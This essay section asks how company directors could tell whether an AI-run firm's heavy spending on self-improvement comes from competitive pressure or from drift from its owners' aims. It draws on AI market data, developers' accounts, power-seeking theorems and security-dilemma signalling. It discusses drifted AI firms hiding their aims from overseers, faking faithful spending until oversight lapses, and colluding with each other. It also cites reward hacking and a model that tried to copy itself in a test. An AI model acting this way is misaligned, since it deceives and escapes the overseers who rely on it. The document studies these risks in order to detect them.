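The payroll company's systems told the board that customers would leave within a year for a rival with better AI. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how fast AI models lose buyers to better ones. It used weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from almost every major AI company and can switch by changing one piece of text in their code. The data cover 358 versions of models from 41 companies, from February 2024 to October 2026. A version's trained model never changes after release, so it does not lose buyers by wearing out.

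Zhang and colleagues called a version "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth for capability when it went on sale. They measured its decline from four weeks after launch, to give buyers time to adopt it. The median frontier version then lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty, and about 96% within a year. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share. The company's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely one company's models substitute for one another. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

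A version can lose market share without losing revenue if the market grows fast enough. The marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less in dollars. The largest developers' total revenue grew more slowly, and if the marketplace had grown at that rate, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

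The timing of releases cannot prove that rivals caused these losses, because rivals release models so often. Each of four leading developers' main models faced between 48 and 74 releases of comparable or better models by other companies over its life. On average, an existing version's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after such a release, but also by about 21% in the few months without one. Zhang and colleagues therefore tracked which models gained the share that others lost. Their method assumes that, apart from the effects of rivals, older versions keep the same appeal if their prices don't change. They attribute 76% to 90% of the loss to rivals when they set the minimum age for these versions anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks, but only 53% when they set it at a year.

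A company that keeps releasing models can move its buyers to the next one. To estimate what would happen to a company that stopped, Zhang and colleagues used a formula from their model of demand:

yearly rate of loss = *θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*

Here *θ* is how strongly buyers respond to capability, *s* is the company's own market share, and *g* is how much rivals' models improve in a year. Capability is measured in standard deviations across models. The estimates are 2.74 for *θ*, 0.27 for a typical leading developer's *s*, and 1.03 for *g*. With unrounded figures, the result is a loss of 2.07 *log points* a year, a measure of continuous decline. A leading developer that stopped releasing models would therefore have *e* to the power of −2.07, or about 13%, of its original market share left after a year, a loss of about 87%.

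This is a prediction rather than an observation of companies that stopped. Zhang and colleagues could check the formula against actual results for single versions, where it predicted a yearly loss of 2.78 log points and the measured loss was 2.56.

The formula also implies that competitors could relieve some but not all of the pressure by agreeing to slow down. If every company with proprietary models stopped improving them, each would still lose about 41% of its share in a year to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. So about three quarters of the pressure on a leading developer comes from its proprietary competitors and the rest from open models. The 41% assumes that open models would keep improving at the old pace, which they might not if their makers learn from the leaders. Three payroll companies that agreed to spend less would have the same problem if a fourth stayed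 out.

### Markets where standing still costs little

For some uses, AI buyers hardly seem to mind an old model. The table shows how long a frontier version takes to lose half its share of the text that models process for each use.

| Use | Part of the marketplace's classified traffic | Time to lose half the share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 21.7% | 14 weeks |
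| Science | 10.3% | 15 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Legal work | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline |

Capability matters more in some uses than in others. A coding agent fails when its model fails, while a trivia app can tolerate mistakes. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, buyers' response to capability is 3.0 in programming, 0.5 in trivia and between 1.5 and 2.3 in the other uses. Across twelve uses, these estimates predict the speed of decline well on average, even for models released after the estimation period.

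Translation is the clearest exception. The formula predicts that a version would lose half its share there in about 22 weeks, but the data show no loss. This is partly because buyers keep adopting a new translation model for most of its first year, which hides any later decline. Measured from each version's early peak, the share falls at about a third of the predicted rate.

A company that sells AI for programming can make a strong case that it would lose most of its market position if it stopped improving for a year. A translation company would struggle to make that case, so a high share of spending on self-improvement is better evidence of drift there.

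Finance is probably the closest match to payroll on this list, but OpenRouter's buyers are unusually free to leave. A payroll customer would have to move its employees' records and tax settings and check that everyone still got the right pay. Zhang and colleagues expect large organisations with negotiated contracts to switch more slowly than the buyers in their data. Developers' own consumer apps probably drop old models just as fast, because the developer changes the default. The directors could ask how many customers have left payroll companies whose software fell behind, and how long they took to leave.

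A model's age also seems to affect its own share of use more than the growth of the applications that rely on it. Zhang and colleagues found that among 277 applications that buy from the marketplace, model versions lost share within the applications that used them, but applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest. So a payroll company with an ageing model might keep growing without spending anything on training if it could buy a better model from someone else.

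### What it costs to keep up

Zhang and colleagues measure what a company loses when its AI stops improving, not what it must spend to keep up. Suppose the formula held for the payroll market, and the company cut its AI spending from $80 million to $60 million. If its AI then improved 10% more slowly than its rivals', it would lose about 19% of its market share in a year. If its AI improved only half as fast, it would lose nearly two thirds. To know whether rivals force the company to spend the last $20 million, the directors would need to know how much that money speeds up the AI's improvement, which they cannot learn from the sales data.

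The paper offers a clue to how much developers invest just to keep up. It estimates that $76 to $86 of every $100 they invest in new versions only replaces value that competitors have made obsolete. The figure is still about $60 or more after adjusting for the falling price of new capability. But if all developers invested less, their models would become obsolete more slowly and each developer would have less to replace.

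A developer's know-how lasts longer than any one model. When a release puts a company ahead of the other leading developers, its lead shrinks by about 40% to 50% over the next year if the company keeps improving, while a frontier version's revenue share shrinks by 96%. Data, methods and partly trained models carry over into the company's later versions. No developer reports how it divides its spending between new versions and this lasting capability. If all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on research computing in 2025 went on new versions, between a fifth and a quarter of it would have added to the value of their models. If half did, about two fifths of the total would have.

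A faithful developer might keep investing even when no single model looks profitable. Models lose buyers so quickly that one costing $1 billion to train would need to reach yearly revenue of roughly $3 billion within a month of launch to repay that cost. But each new model builds on what the company learned from earlier ones, so the owners can reasonably judge a series of models together.

### Whether the race spends too much

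Rivalry can push firms to spend more than is good for them as a group, as in the layoff model. But Zhang and colleagues find that AI developers racing each other invest too little when the benefit to customers is counted.

When a developer improves its model, it takes profit from its rivals. It ignores their loss, which pushes it to invest too much. But it also ignores what customers gain beyond what they pay, which pushes it to invest too little. In the main estimate, rivals lose $74 for every $100 of this extra gain to customers, so the two groups together are $26 better off. A further improvement is worth 17% more to developers and customers together than to the developer making it.

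The result assumes that a better product draws buyers from its competitors in proportion to their size, that developers choose launch prices that maximise profit, and that rivals do not change their investment plans in response. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the last assumption in a simulated game between developers and got the same answer wherever the game had a stable solution of the simplest kind. They had no clean experiment on how buyers respond to prices, but estimates of rivals' losses from several methods ranged from 15% to 89% of the gains customers did not pay for. The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone else, and accidents or a loss of human control could reverse the conclusion if they did enough harm.

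Customers' gains matter less to owners who want only profit. In the simulated game, a cartel of developers would release models less often than competing developers do. The owners of the three payroll companies might likewise all want lower spending, even though their customers would benefit from more. Rivalry may therefore force a company to spend more than its principals would choose if its directors answer only to the owners, but the same spending may be too low if the directors answer to a public body that cares about customers.

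### What three developers spent in 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI companies, has broken down the spending of Anthropic and of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The spending shares in the table are calculated from its figures.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
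| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4,500m | $53m | $27m |
| Total spending | $9,700m | $314m | $312m |
| Computing for research and development | $4,100m | $142m | $183m |
| Other computing, mainly to serve customers | $2,700m | $38m | $9m |
| Staff and everything else | $2,900m | $134m | $120m |
| Research computing as a share of total spending | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Research computing as a share of all computing costs | 60% | 79% | 95% |

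The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's own projections late in the year, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. The revenue figure, though, is supported by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter analysis of the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, which gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025.

Research computing excludes researchers' pay, so counting it alone understates the self-investment share. If all the spending in the "staff and everything else" row also went on improving AI, the share would be 72% at Anthropic, 88% at MiniMax and 97% at Z.ai. On these figures, Anthropic's share was between 42% and 72% in 2025. It could not have reached the payroll company's 80%, even though Anthropic sells AI in the market where models lose buyers fastest. The two Chinese companies could have passed 80%, but they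 had few customers to serve, which makes any other spending a larger share of their total.

All three companies also spent far more than they earned. Anthropic spent about $2.20 for each dollar of revenue, MiniMax about $6 and Z.ai almost $12, so investors paid for much of the research. A payroll company funded only by its customers' fees could not have spent this way. The developers had none of the free cash flow that worried Jensen, since they had to keep raising money from investors.

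### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

Anthropic's computing costs fell relative to its revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent $2.334 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, about twice its revenue of $1.163 billion. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.945 billion, about 55% of its revenue of $16.286 billion.

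Competition did not ease in the meantime. Parekh describes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's Grok following Anthropic's successful coding and office products with their own. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. So a developer's computing costs can fall by almost three quarters relative to its revenue even in a fierce race.

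These figures combine computing for research with computing for customers, and they compare it with revenue instead of total spending. Adding operating losses to revenue gives total spending of about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing therefore fell from about 72% of Anthropic's spending to 53%, so research computing was at most 53% in early 2026. Measured in dollars, the company was still competing harder, since its computing bill almost quadrupled.

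The payroll company's directors could use these accounts to revise their assumption that a faithful firm under heavy rivalry would show a share above 70% with probability 0.9. Three human-run developers are a small sample, but Anthropic's record suggests a lower probability for a large company with many paying customers. If the directors use 0.6 and leave the probability for a drifted firm at 0.95, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. A high share then raises their estimate of drift from 10% to about 15%, rather than to 10.5%.

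Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating expenses rose again in the third quarter, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and that it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blames $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing booked years ahead, and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

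A company that pays extra for computing at short notice is probably in a hurry, but its rivals may not be the cause. It may have needed the computing for customers who were already waiting. It may also have planned badly. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic admits it once underestimated how much computing it would need. A payroll company that made the same mistake could truthfully tell its board that it had no choice this quarter, even though better planning would have given it other options.

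Anthropic also seems to have plenty of financial slack. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost fifteen times its computing bill for the previous six months. But by November it had committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Some of its agreements require minimum payments whether or not customers want the computing, so these contracts will force part of its spending in later years, whatever its rivals do. If the payroll company's systems cited contracts like these to justify the 80%, the directors should ask who signed them and what choice the company had at the time.

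### What developers say forces them

Anthropic, a human-run company, has given its future shareholders a version of the competitive-pressure explanation by telling them that competition requires it to hand over the work of improving AI to AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the company's core plan is "closing the loop" and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails. The phrase is Anthropic's term for a future stage in which AI agents can build and train new models. That stage may be close, since Rijo reports that Anthropic expects it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules.

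The formula for lost share makes the claim plausible under certain conditions. If rivals automated their research and their models began to improve 50% faster, while Anthropic kept to its present pace, Anthropic would lose nearly two thirds of its position in a year. But this assumes that automation would speed up rivals that much and that buyers would care as much about capability as they do now. Each leading developer could make the same argument about the others.

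A statement of this kind is limited evidence of competitive pressure. Companies have to describe the risks to their business before they sell shares, and Mills notes that Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages. A warning about rivals protects the company if it later falls behind, and gives investors a reason to pay for more computing. How quickly buyers leave old models is better evidence, because it does not depend on what companies want people to believe.

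Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and acknowledges that the models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Safety is part of what Anthropic promises its principals, so this supports the view that competition can draw a firm away from its principals' aims without anyone intending it.

Anthropic's managers have also cited competition as a reason for a decision they defend on its merits. When the company loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). The company called the change a pragmatic response to new political and competitive conditions and denied that it had given in to the market. An overseer could accept Kaplan's account of what rivals would do and still disagree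 with the decision, since a firm can choose restraint even if it knows this would not stop the race.

Whether a decision like that is faithful depends on whose wishes count. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, while the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders might want the company to match its rivals' spending when spending less would better serve its stated purpose. The overseer of an AI-run firm with a similar charter would have to decide how to weigh these interests before asking whether competition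 had forced the firm to act against them.

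## Whether a drifted firm would spend differently

The directors have assumed so far that a drifted firm shows a high self-investment share with probability 0.95. They base that figure on instrumental convergence, the idea from Omohundro and Bostrom that greater ability helps with almost any aim. If drifted firms are less eager to improve themselves than this implies, a high share is weaker evidence of drift than the directors think, and could even be evidence against it. If the true figure is 0.5, and a faithful firm under heavy rivalry shows a high share with probability 0.6, as Anthropic's accounts suggested, the likelihood ratio is about 0.83. A high share then lowers the estimated probability of drift from 10% to 8.5%.

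Nobody has a drifted firm to study, so the evidence consists of proofs about idealised agents, arguments about what such agents would try to avoid, and a few small experiments.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives one of the best-known formal versions of the claim that capable agents tend to seek power. Its agent moves between a finite number of states, such as positions in a video game, receives a reward in each, and always follows the best possible plan for those rewards. A discount rate, *γ*, sets how patient the agent is. At 0 it maximizes only its reward at the next step, and at 1 it maximizes only its average reward in the long run.

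They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the many rewards it might have:

power of state *s* = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of (best total reward starting from *s* − reward in *s* itself)

The first factor keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers is higher on average than a single one.

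Suppose a patient firm can close down for good, or stay open and later settle into one of three businesses, giving four possible endings. If we assign any four different rewards to these endings in every possible order, each ending gets the top reward equally often, so staying open is best in three quarters of the cases. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. If the long-run outcomes of one choice include a copy of those of another, meaning a subset that matches them once some labels are swapped, then the first choice is at least as good under most arrangements of the rewards. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even when the rewards are unrelated to the game's normal score.

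The condition about copies limits what the theorem can show about a budget. A payroll company that spends $80 million on training a model can't also use that money to buy a competitor or build its reserves. Training also has uncertain results, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their condition hard to meet. They only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent with a discount rate of 0 ignores how many options it will have later, so the tendency to keep options open can disappear.

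*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that do not always find the best plan. This makes the result more relevant to real AI systems, but it is still about most of the goals an agent could have.

### What the theorems leave out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. People often confuse the two. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, a drifted payroll company might find better AI useful and still spend the money on something it wanted more.

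Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions, since developers do not choose them at random. He imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is shut down with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep. It can move between these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either a sensible agent would recognise Dreamland as another way of being shut down and stay out, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, or it would go in, in which case developers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless.

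Budgets raise the same problem. If a model of the payroll company lists a hundred research projects and one way to cut fees, most possible firms will seem to choose research, but if it lists one research programme and a thousand price plans, most will seem to choose lower fees.

Some of Thorstad's case matters less here because his main target is the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. A firm can spend 80% of its budget on improving itself without seeking such power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he adds that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, though nobody would need to fear it. Drift in a firm can also be slight. If the payroll company's systems cared a little more about growth than the owners do, their budget would hardly differ from one that followed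 the owners' priorities exactly.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent whose desires were drawn at random. He assumes that the expected strength of the agent's desire is the same for every outcome, that the agent is as likely to want an outcome more than expected as less, and that how much it wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants another. Under these assumptions, an agent choosing between two actions is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, it is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, if its desire for each outcome is drawn from the same bell curve.

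Suppose the payroll company can raise its dividend, cut its fees or train a new model. The first two each have one certain result, and training has four equally likely results. A firm whose desires were chosen at random would have a 28% chance of picking training and a 36% chance of picking each of the others. Training averages over four results that the firm may like or dislike, so it is less often the best or worst choice. Gallow suspects that improving one's own mind leaves more to chance than most actions, because an agent cannot foresee what it will choose afterwards.

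He also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, which could favour training. An agent that can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others will usually wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be its favourite of the ten. Training a better model might give the payroll company many new products to choose from. His results therefore include one effect that could favour training and another that could work against it, and which is larger depends on the decision.

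Gallow's weakest assumption is that desires for different outcomes are unrelated. A firm that wants growth will like 10% growth almost as much as 11%. If the four results of training all mean faster growth, the firm will value them similarly, and the uncertainty will do little to deter it from training.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more sympathetic to the original claim. Tarsney assumes only that random goals favour no outcome in advance, that no set of goals is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. He defines an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the range is wider in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

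In practice, one option seldom offers more of everything than another. Tarsney proves that when neither does, no measure of power can rank all the options and still predict what a random agent will do. For example, suppose a firm faces ten possible outcomes. One option lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

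| What the firm wants | Chance of success if it can rule one out | Chance of success if it can favour one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anything except one bad outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Only one particular outcome | 11% | 25% |

A drifted payroll company that only wanted to avoid being shut down would resemble the firm in the first row. It might put its money into lawyers, cash reserves and a reliable service. A drifted company with a single ambitious goal would have more use for better AI.

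Tarsney expects most agents to find power attractive when they have a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. He thinks instrumental convergence may have little predictive value in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things an agent wants. The assumption of 0.95 is therefore much safer for a developer that could leave every competitor behind than for one of three firms selling payroll software.

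### Why a drifted AI might not want a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People fear more capable AI because it may have different goals and be too powerful to stop, and an AI system that builds a better one faces the same danger.

Training a successor on the same goal may not give it that goal, because AI systems often learn to value something that merely accompanied success in training. In one experiment that Salib describes, an agent earned rewards for opening chests in a setting where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

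Suppose the payroll company's systems now have the goal of gaining as many customers as possible. They train a successor using the same measures of success, but its goal becomes revenue per customer. The successor may be better at business, but it will drop thousands of small clients that the old systems would have kept. To prevent this, the old systems would need to find their own goals among billions of parameters and transfer them, which is roughly the problem people have not solved.

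Salib expects AI systems to learn to recognise this danger first, then to improve themselves, and only later to keep a successor's goals the same as their own. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, at least if the AI systems can influence it.

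Today's models help build their successors, but people direct this work, so it does not show what the models would do with a budget of their own.

An AI system could run on faster chips or copy itself without any new training, which might leave its goals intact. Salib thinks faster hardware would be relatively safe, though a much faster system might come to want different things. Copying carries a less obvious risk. If a system wants to win customers for itself, its copy will want to win them for the copy, and the two will compete. Gradual changes to the system's own code are not clearly safer. Salib points out that once its goals had shifted, the new system would not want to change back.

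He also assumes that an AI system cares whether its goals survive. Gallow's results partly support this, since an agent with random desires is more likely than not to keep them in many simple decisions. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. A drifted system that accepted this would have less reason to hold back from self-improvement. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the more common view that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will.

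Competition gives a drifted firm more reason to risk building a successor that may not share its goals. Suppose the firm values its future at 1 if it keeps its present AI, at 3 if it builds a better one that shares its goals, and at 0 if the better one does not. It should build the successor if the chance of success is above one in three. If rivals are about to overtake it, and keeping the present AI is therefore worth only 0.3, a chance above one in ten is enough. Salib accepts that an arms race could push AI systems into improvements that none of them wants. But he thinks they might avoid such a race more easily than people can, by showing one another their code or by reasoning that a copy of themselves will act as they do.

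The three payroll companies' systems could coordinate in this way only if they could inspect one another's private code. If they did coordinate, the companies might all agree to spend less on AI, and a low share of spending on AI across the market could then be a sign of drifted firms working together.

A faithful firm should also worry about its successor, but it can show each new model to the directors, run any test they ask for and let them reject the result. A drifted firm cannot ask the directors to check that a new model shares its secret aims. This gives a faithful firm an advantage in self-improvement, and it is the best reason to think that a high share of spending on self-improvement could count against drift. The effect should be strongest where rivals are weakest, because a drifted firm there can wait. Suppose that in such a market a drifted firm would show a high share with probability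 0.5 instead of 0.95, and a faithful firm would still do so with probability 0.2. A high share would then raise the directors' estimate of drift from 10% to 22%, instead of to 35%.

### What AI agents have done in tests

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built a set of tasks called InstrumentalEval to look for instrumental goals in language models. They compared models trained heavily by reinforcement learning to reach goals, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. They expected the models trained to reach goals to be more prone to pursuing means nobody had asked for. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

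This is some evidence that an AI system can try to copy itself when its instructions mention only profit. But copying is closer to expansion than to self-improvement. The model did not have to give up dividends or customers to make a copy, and no competitor was about to take its market. A faithful but careless system that thought copies would help its owners could behave the same way.

The agent that hoarded keys kept a habit that had worked in training, without having worked out that keys would be useful for many goals. Similarly, AI systems that learned to run companies when more computing power always brought more customers might keep buying it after it stopped helping. The payroll company could then spend a high share of its budget on self-improvement without any plan to gain power or pressure from rivals.

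Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will grow with ability, because systems trained on a wide range of material understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it, but an AI running a firm makes thousands of small budget choices that nobody presents to it as moral questions. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* became less truthful through small choices like how to word a sales pitch.

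A more useful test would put AI agents in charge of a simulated company for many years and let them divide its income between owners, customers and their own improvement. Researchers could give some agents a hidden aim, add and remove rivals, and vary how much an improvement helps. If agents instructed to serve their owners kept paying for upgrades that brought those owners nothing, competition could not explain the spending.

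### Three aims and the budgets they would produce

Drifted firms could want different things. One that wanted influence over the distant future might come closest to the agents described by Bostrom and by Turner and colleagues. It would probably invest heavily in better AI, because it could wait years for a return and better AI would make almost any goal it chose later easier to reach. It would also have the most reason to hide its drift. If it knew that the directors were watching the share it spent on self-improvement, it could match a faithful firm's share until it no longer needed the directors' approval.

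A firm that wants reward in the near term would have less reason to spend on self-improvement. Its systems might care about this quarter's customer ratings, for instance, because their training rewarded high ratings. A model that will be ready in two years would not raise those ratings. Cheating may also be easier than improving. Thorstad mentions an agent that put a bucket over its head because its task was to minimise the number of dry tomato plants it could see. A payroll company that aimed to reduce reported errors could close its complaints line, which would cost almost nothing and leave the self-investment share low.

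A firm that wants to be bigger would resemble Jensen's managers, who preferred growth to dividends. It would buy whatever adds the most size per dollar. If $10 million buys a competitor with 50,000 customers, and the same money spent on AI would attract 30,000, it will buy the competitor. The share of its spending that goes to self-improvement could therefore be high or low, depending on the prices of other companies. The measured share also depends on what the overseer counts, since a data centre adds to a firm's size but may appear in the accounts as an investment in AI.

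Patience and the value placed on winning can offset each other. Suppose the two companies in the simple contest compete for a market worth $100 million to a faithful firm's owners, but the winner receives it only after three years. The owners value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so the prize is worth $72.9 million to them now. The table shows what different firms would spend against a faithful rival if each firm has a budget of $50 million.

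| Firm | Value of winning, in three years | Value today of a dollar next year | Spending on AI | Self-investment share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | $100m | 90 cents | $18.2m | 36% |
| Drifted, wants winning more | $200m | 90 cents | $32.4m | 65% |
| Drifted, more patient | $100m | 99 cents | $23.8m | 48% |
| Drifted, wants winning more but impatient | $200m | 70 cents | $17.1m | 34% |

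The impatient drifted firm values winning twice as highly as its owners do, yet it spends slightly less than a faithful firm. Patience alone adds about $5.5 million of spending, or 11% of the budget. But a faithful firm with very patient owners, such as a charitable trust, would spend just as much as the patient drifted firm, so the directors couldn't tell the two apart by spending alone.

The directors could replace the single figure of 0.95 with a guess for each aim. The weights and probabilities below are invented.

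| Aim of a drifted firm | Share of drifted firms | Probability of a high share, no serious rivals | Probability of a high share, heavy rivalry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term influence | 40% | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Near-term reward | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expansion in size | 30% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| All drifted firms | 100% | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Without serious rivals, a faithful firm has a 0.2 probability of spending a high share on self-improvement, and seeing a high share now raises the estimated probability of drift from 10% to 22%. Under heavy rivalry, the faithful firm's probability is 0.6, and a high share raises the estimate to 12%. The change matters more for a low share. Without rivals, a low share used to cut the estimate to 0.7% but now cuts it only to 6.4%, because many drifted firms would rather inflate their ratings or buy a competitor than improve their AI.

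A high share also suggests that a firm, if it has drifted, wants long-term influence. On these figures, about 70% of drifted high spenders in a market without rivals want it, compared with 40% of all drifted firms. Firms that want long-term influence would do the most to make their accounts look innocent.

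## Observations that could tell a pressed firm from a drifted one

The payroll company's directors need evidence besides the size of the AI budget. Diplomats have long had a similar problem. A neighbour that buys more guns may be planning an attack or may only fear one, and an observer cannot tell which by counting the guns.

### Fear and greed between states

The political scientist Jervis (1978) gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The *security dilemma* is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. As a result, two states that want only to keep what they have can end up in an arms race that neither wanted. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off the trade of any country with a coast. When Germany started building a powerful fleet before the First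 World War, Britain objected that the fleet could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis thinks the British were half right, but they often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies were to British ships.

Observers can misread such a race in either direction. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors. He said any country that felt threatened should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, a frightened country proves its guilt by complaining. British leaders made the opposite mistake when they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Directors could repeat Acheson's mistake by taking every large AI budget as a sign of drift, or the British one by believing every plea of competitive pressure.

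Jervis suggests looking for behaviour that a peaceful state would not show. If forts and fixed guns protect a country at least as well as tanks do, a state that wants only safety can rely on them, and its neighbours can see that it does. States reason this way when a rival arms beyond its needs. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler's arms programme was defensive. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons.

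The payroll company's directors could ask the same about each part of the AI budget. Training a model to catch tax errors helps to keep customers, while training it to plan takeovers of other companies does not, unless somebody asked for that. But most improvements in AI are general, and a model that reasons better will be better at both. Weapons, too, can often serve both attack and defence. Tanks led the German attack on France in 1940, and French tanks could have stopped it if the French had concentrated them properly. Hitler also built a line of forts, as the French did, because aggressors want protection too. So a purchase is useful evidence mainly in the rare cases where it has no plausible use in serving customers.

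### A signal that a greedy state would not pay for

A peaceful state cannot prove its intentions by announcing them, because a greedy state would make the same announcement. It needs a *costly signal*, an action that a greedy state would be unwilling to copy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other with such signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

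Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe Kydd's model as a game with two rounds. In each round, both states choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and each sees what the other did before the next round. The payoffs are:

| Outcome | Payoff to a peaceful state | Payoff to a greedy state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
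| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Both kinds of state lose equally if the other exploits them, but only the greedy one prefers exploiting to cooperating. Suppose the first round is worth a fraction *a* of the second, and each state thinks the other is peaceful with probability *t*, which is below one half. A greedy state could cooperate in the first round to win trust and then exploit the other in the second. Faking costs it *a*, whatever the other state does. It gains 2 in the second round if the other state is peaceful, so an average of 2*t*. Faking therefore does not pay if *a* is above 2*t*. The same arithmetic for a peaceful state shows that it will risk cooperating as long as *a* is below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The signal separates the two kinds when:

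2*t* < *a* < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*)

If each state gives the other a 20% chance of being peaceful, the first round must be worth between 40% and 67% of the second for cooperation to distinguish peaceful states from greedy ones. At 10%, the range narrows to between 20% and 25%, but it never closes completely. Above the range, even peaceful states refuse to cooperate, and below it, greedy states cooperate too, so cooperation is little evidence that a state is peaceful.

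Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. Cooperation built trust best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted, but the effect was much smaller than he predicted. Peaceful players often failed to cooperate even after the most credible signals, and low initial trust did more harm than the model predicts. Nobody has run the experiment with AI systems in charge of firms, but the results suggest that directors may remain unsure after a well-designed test.

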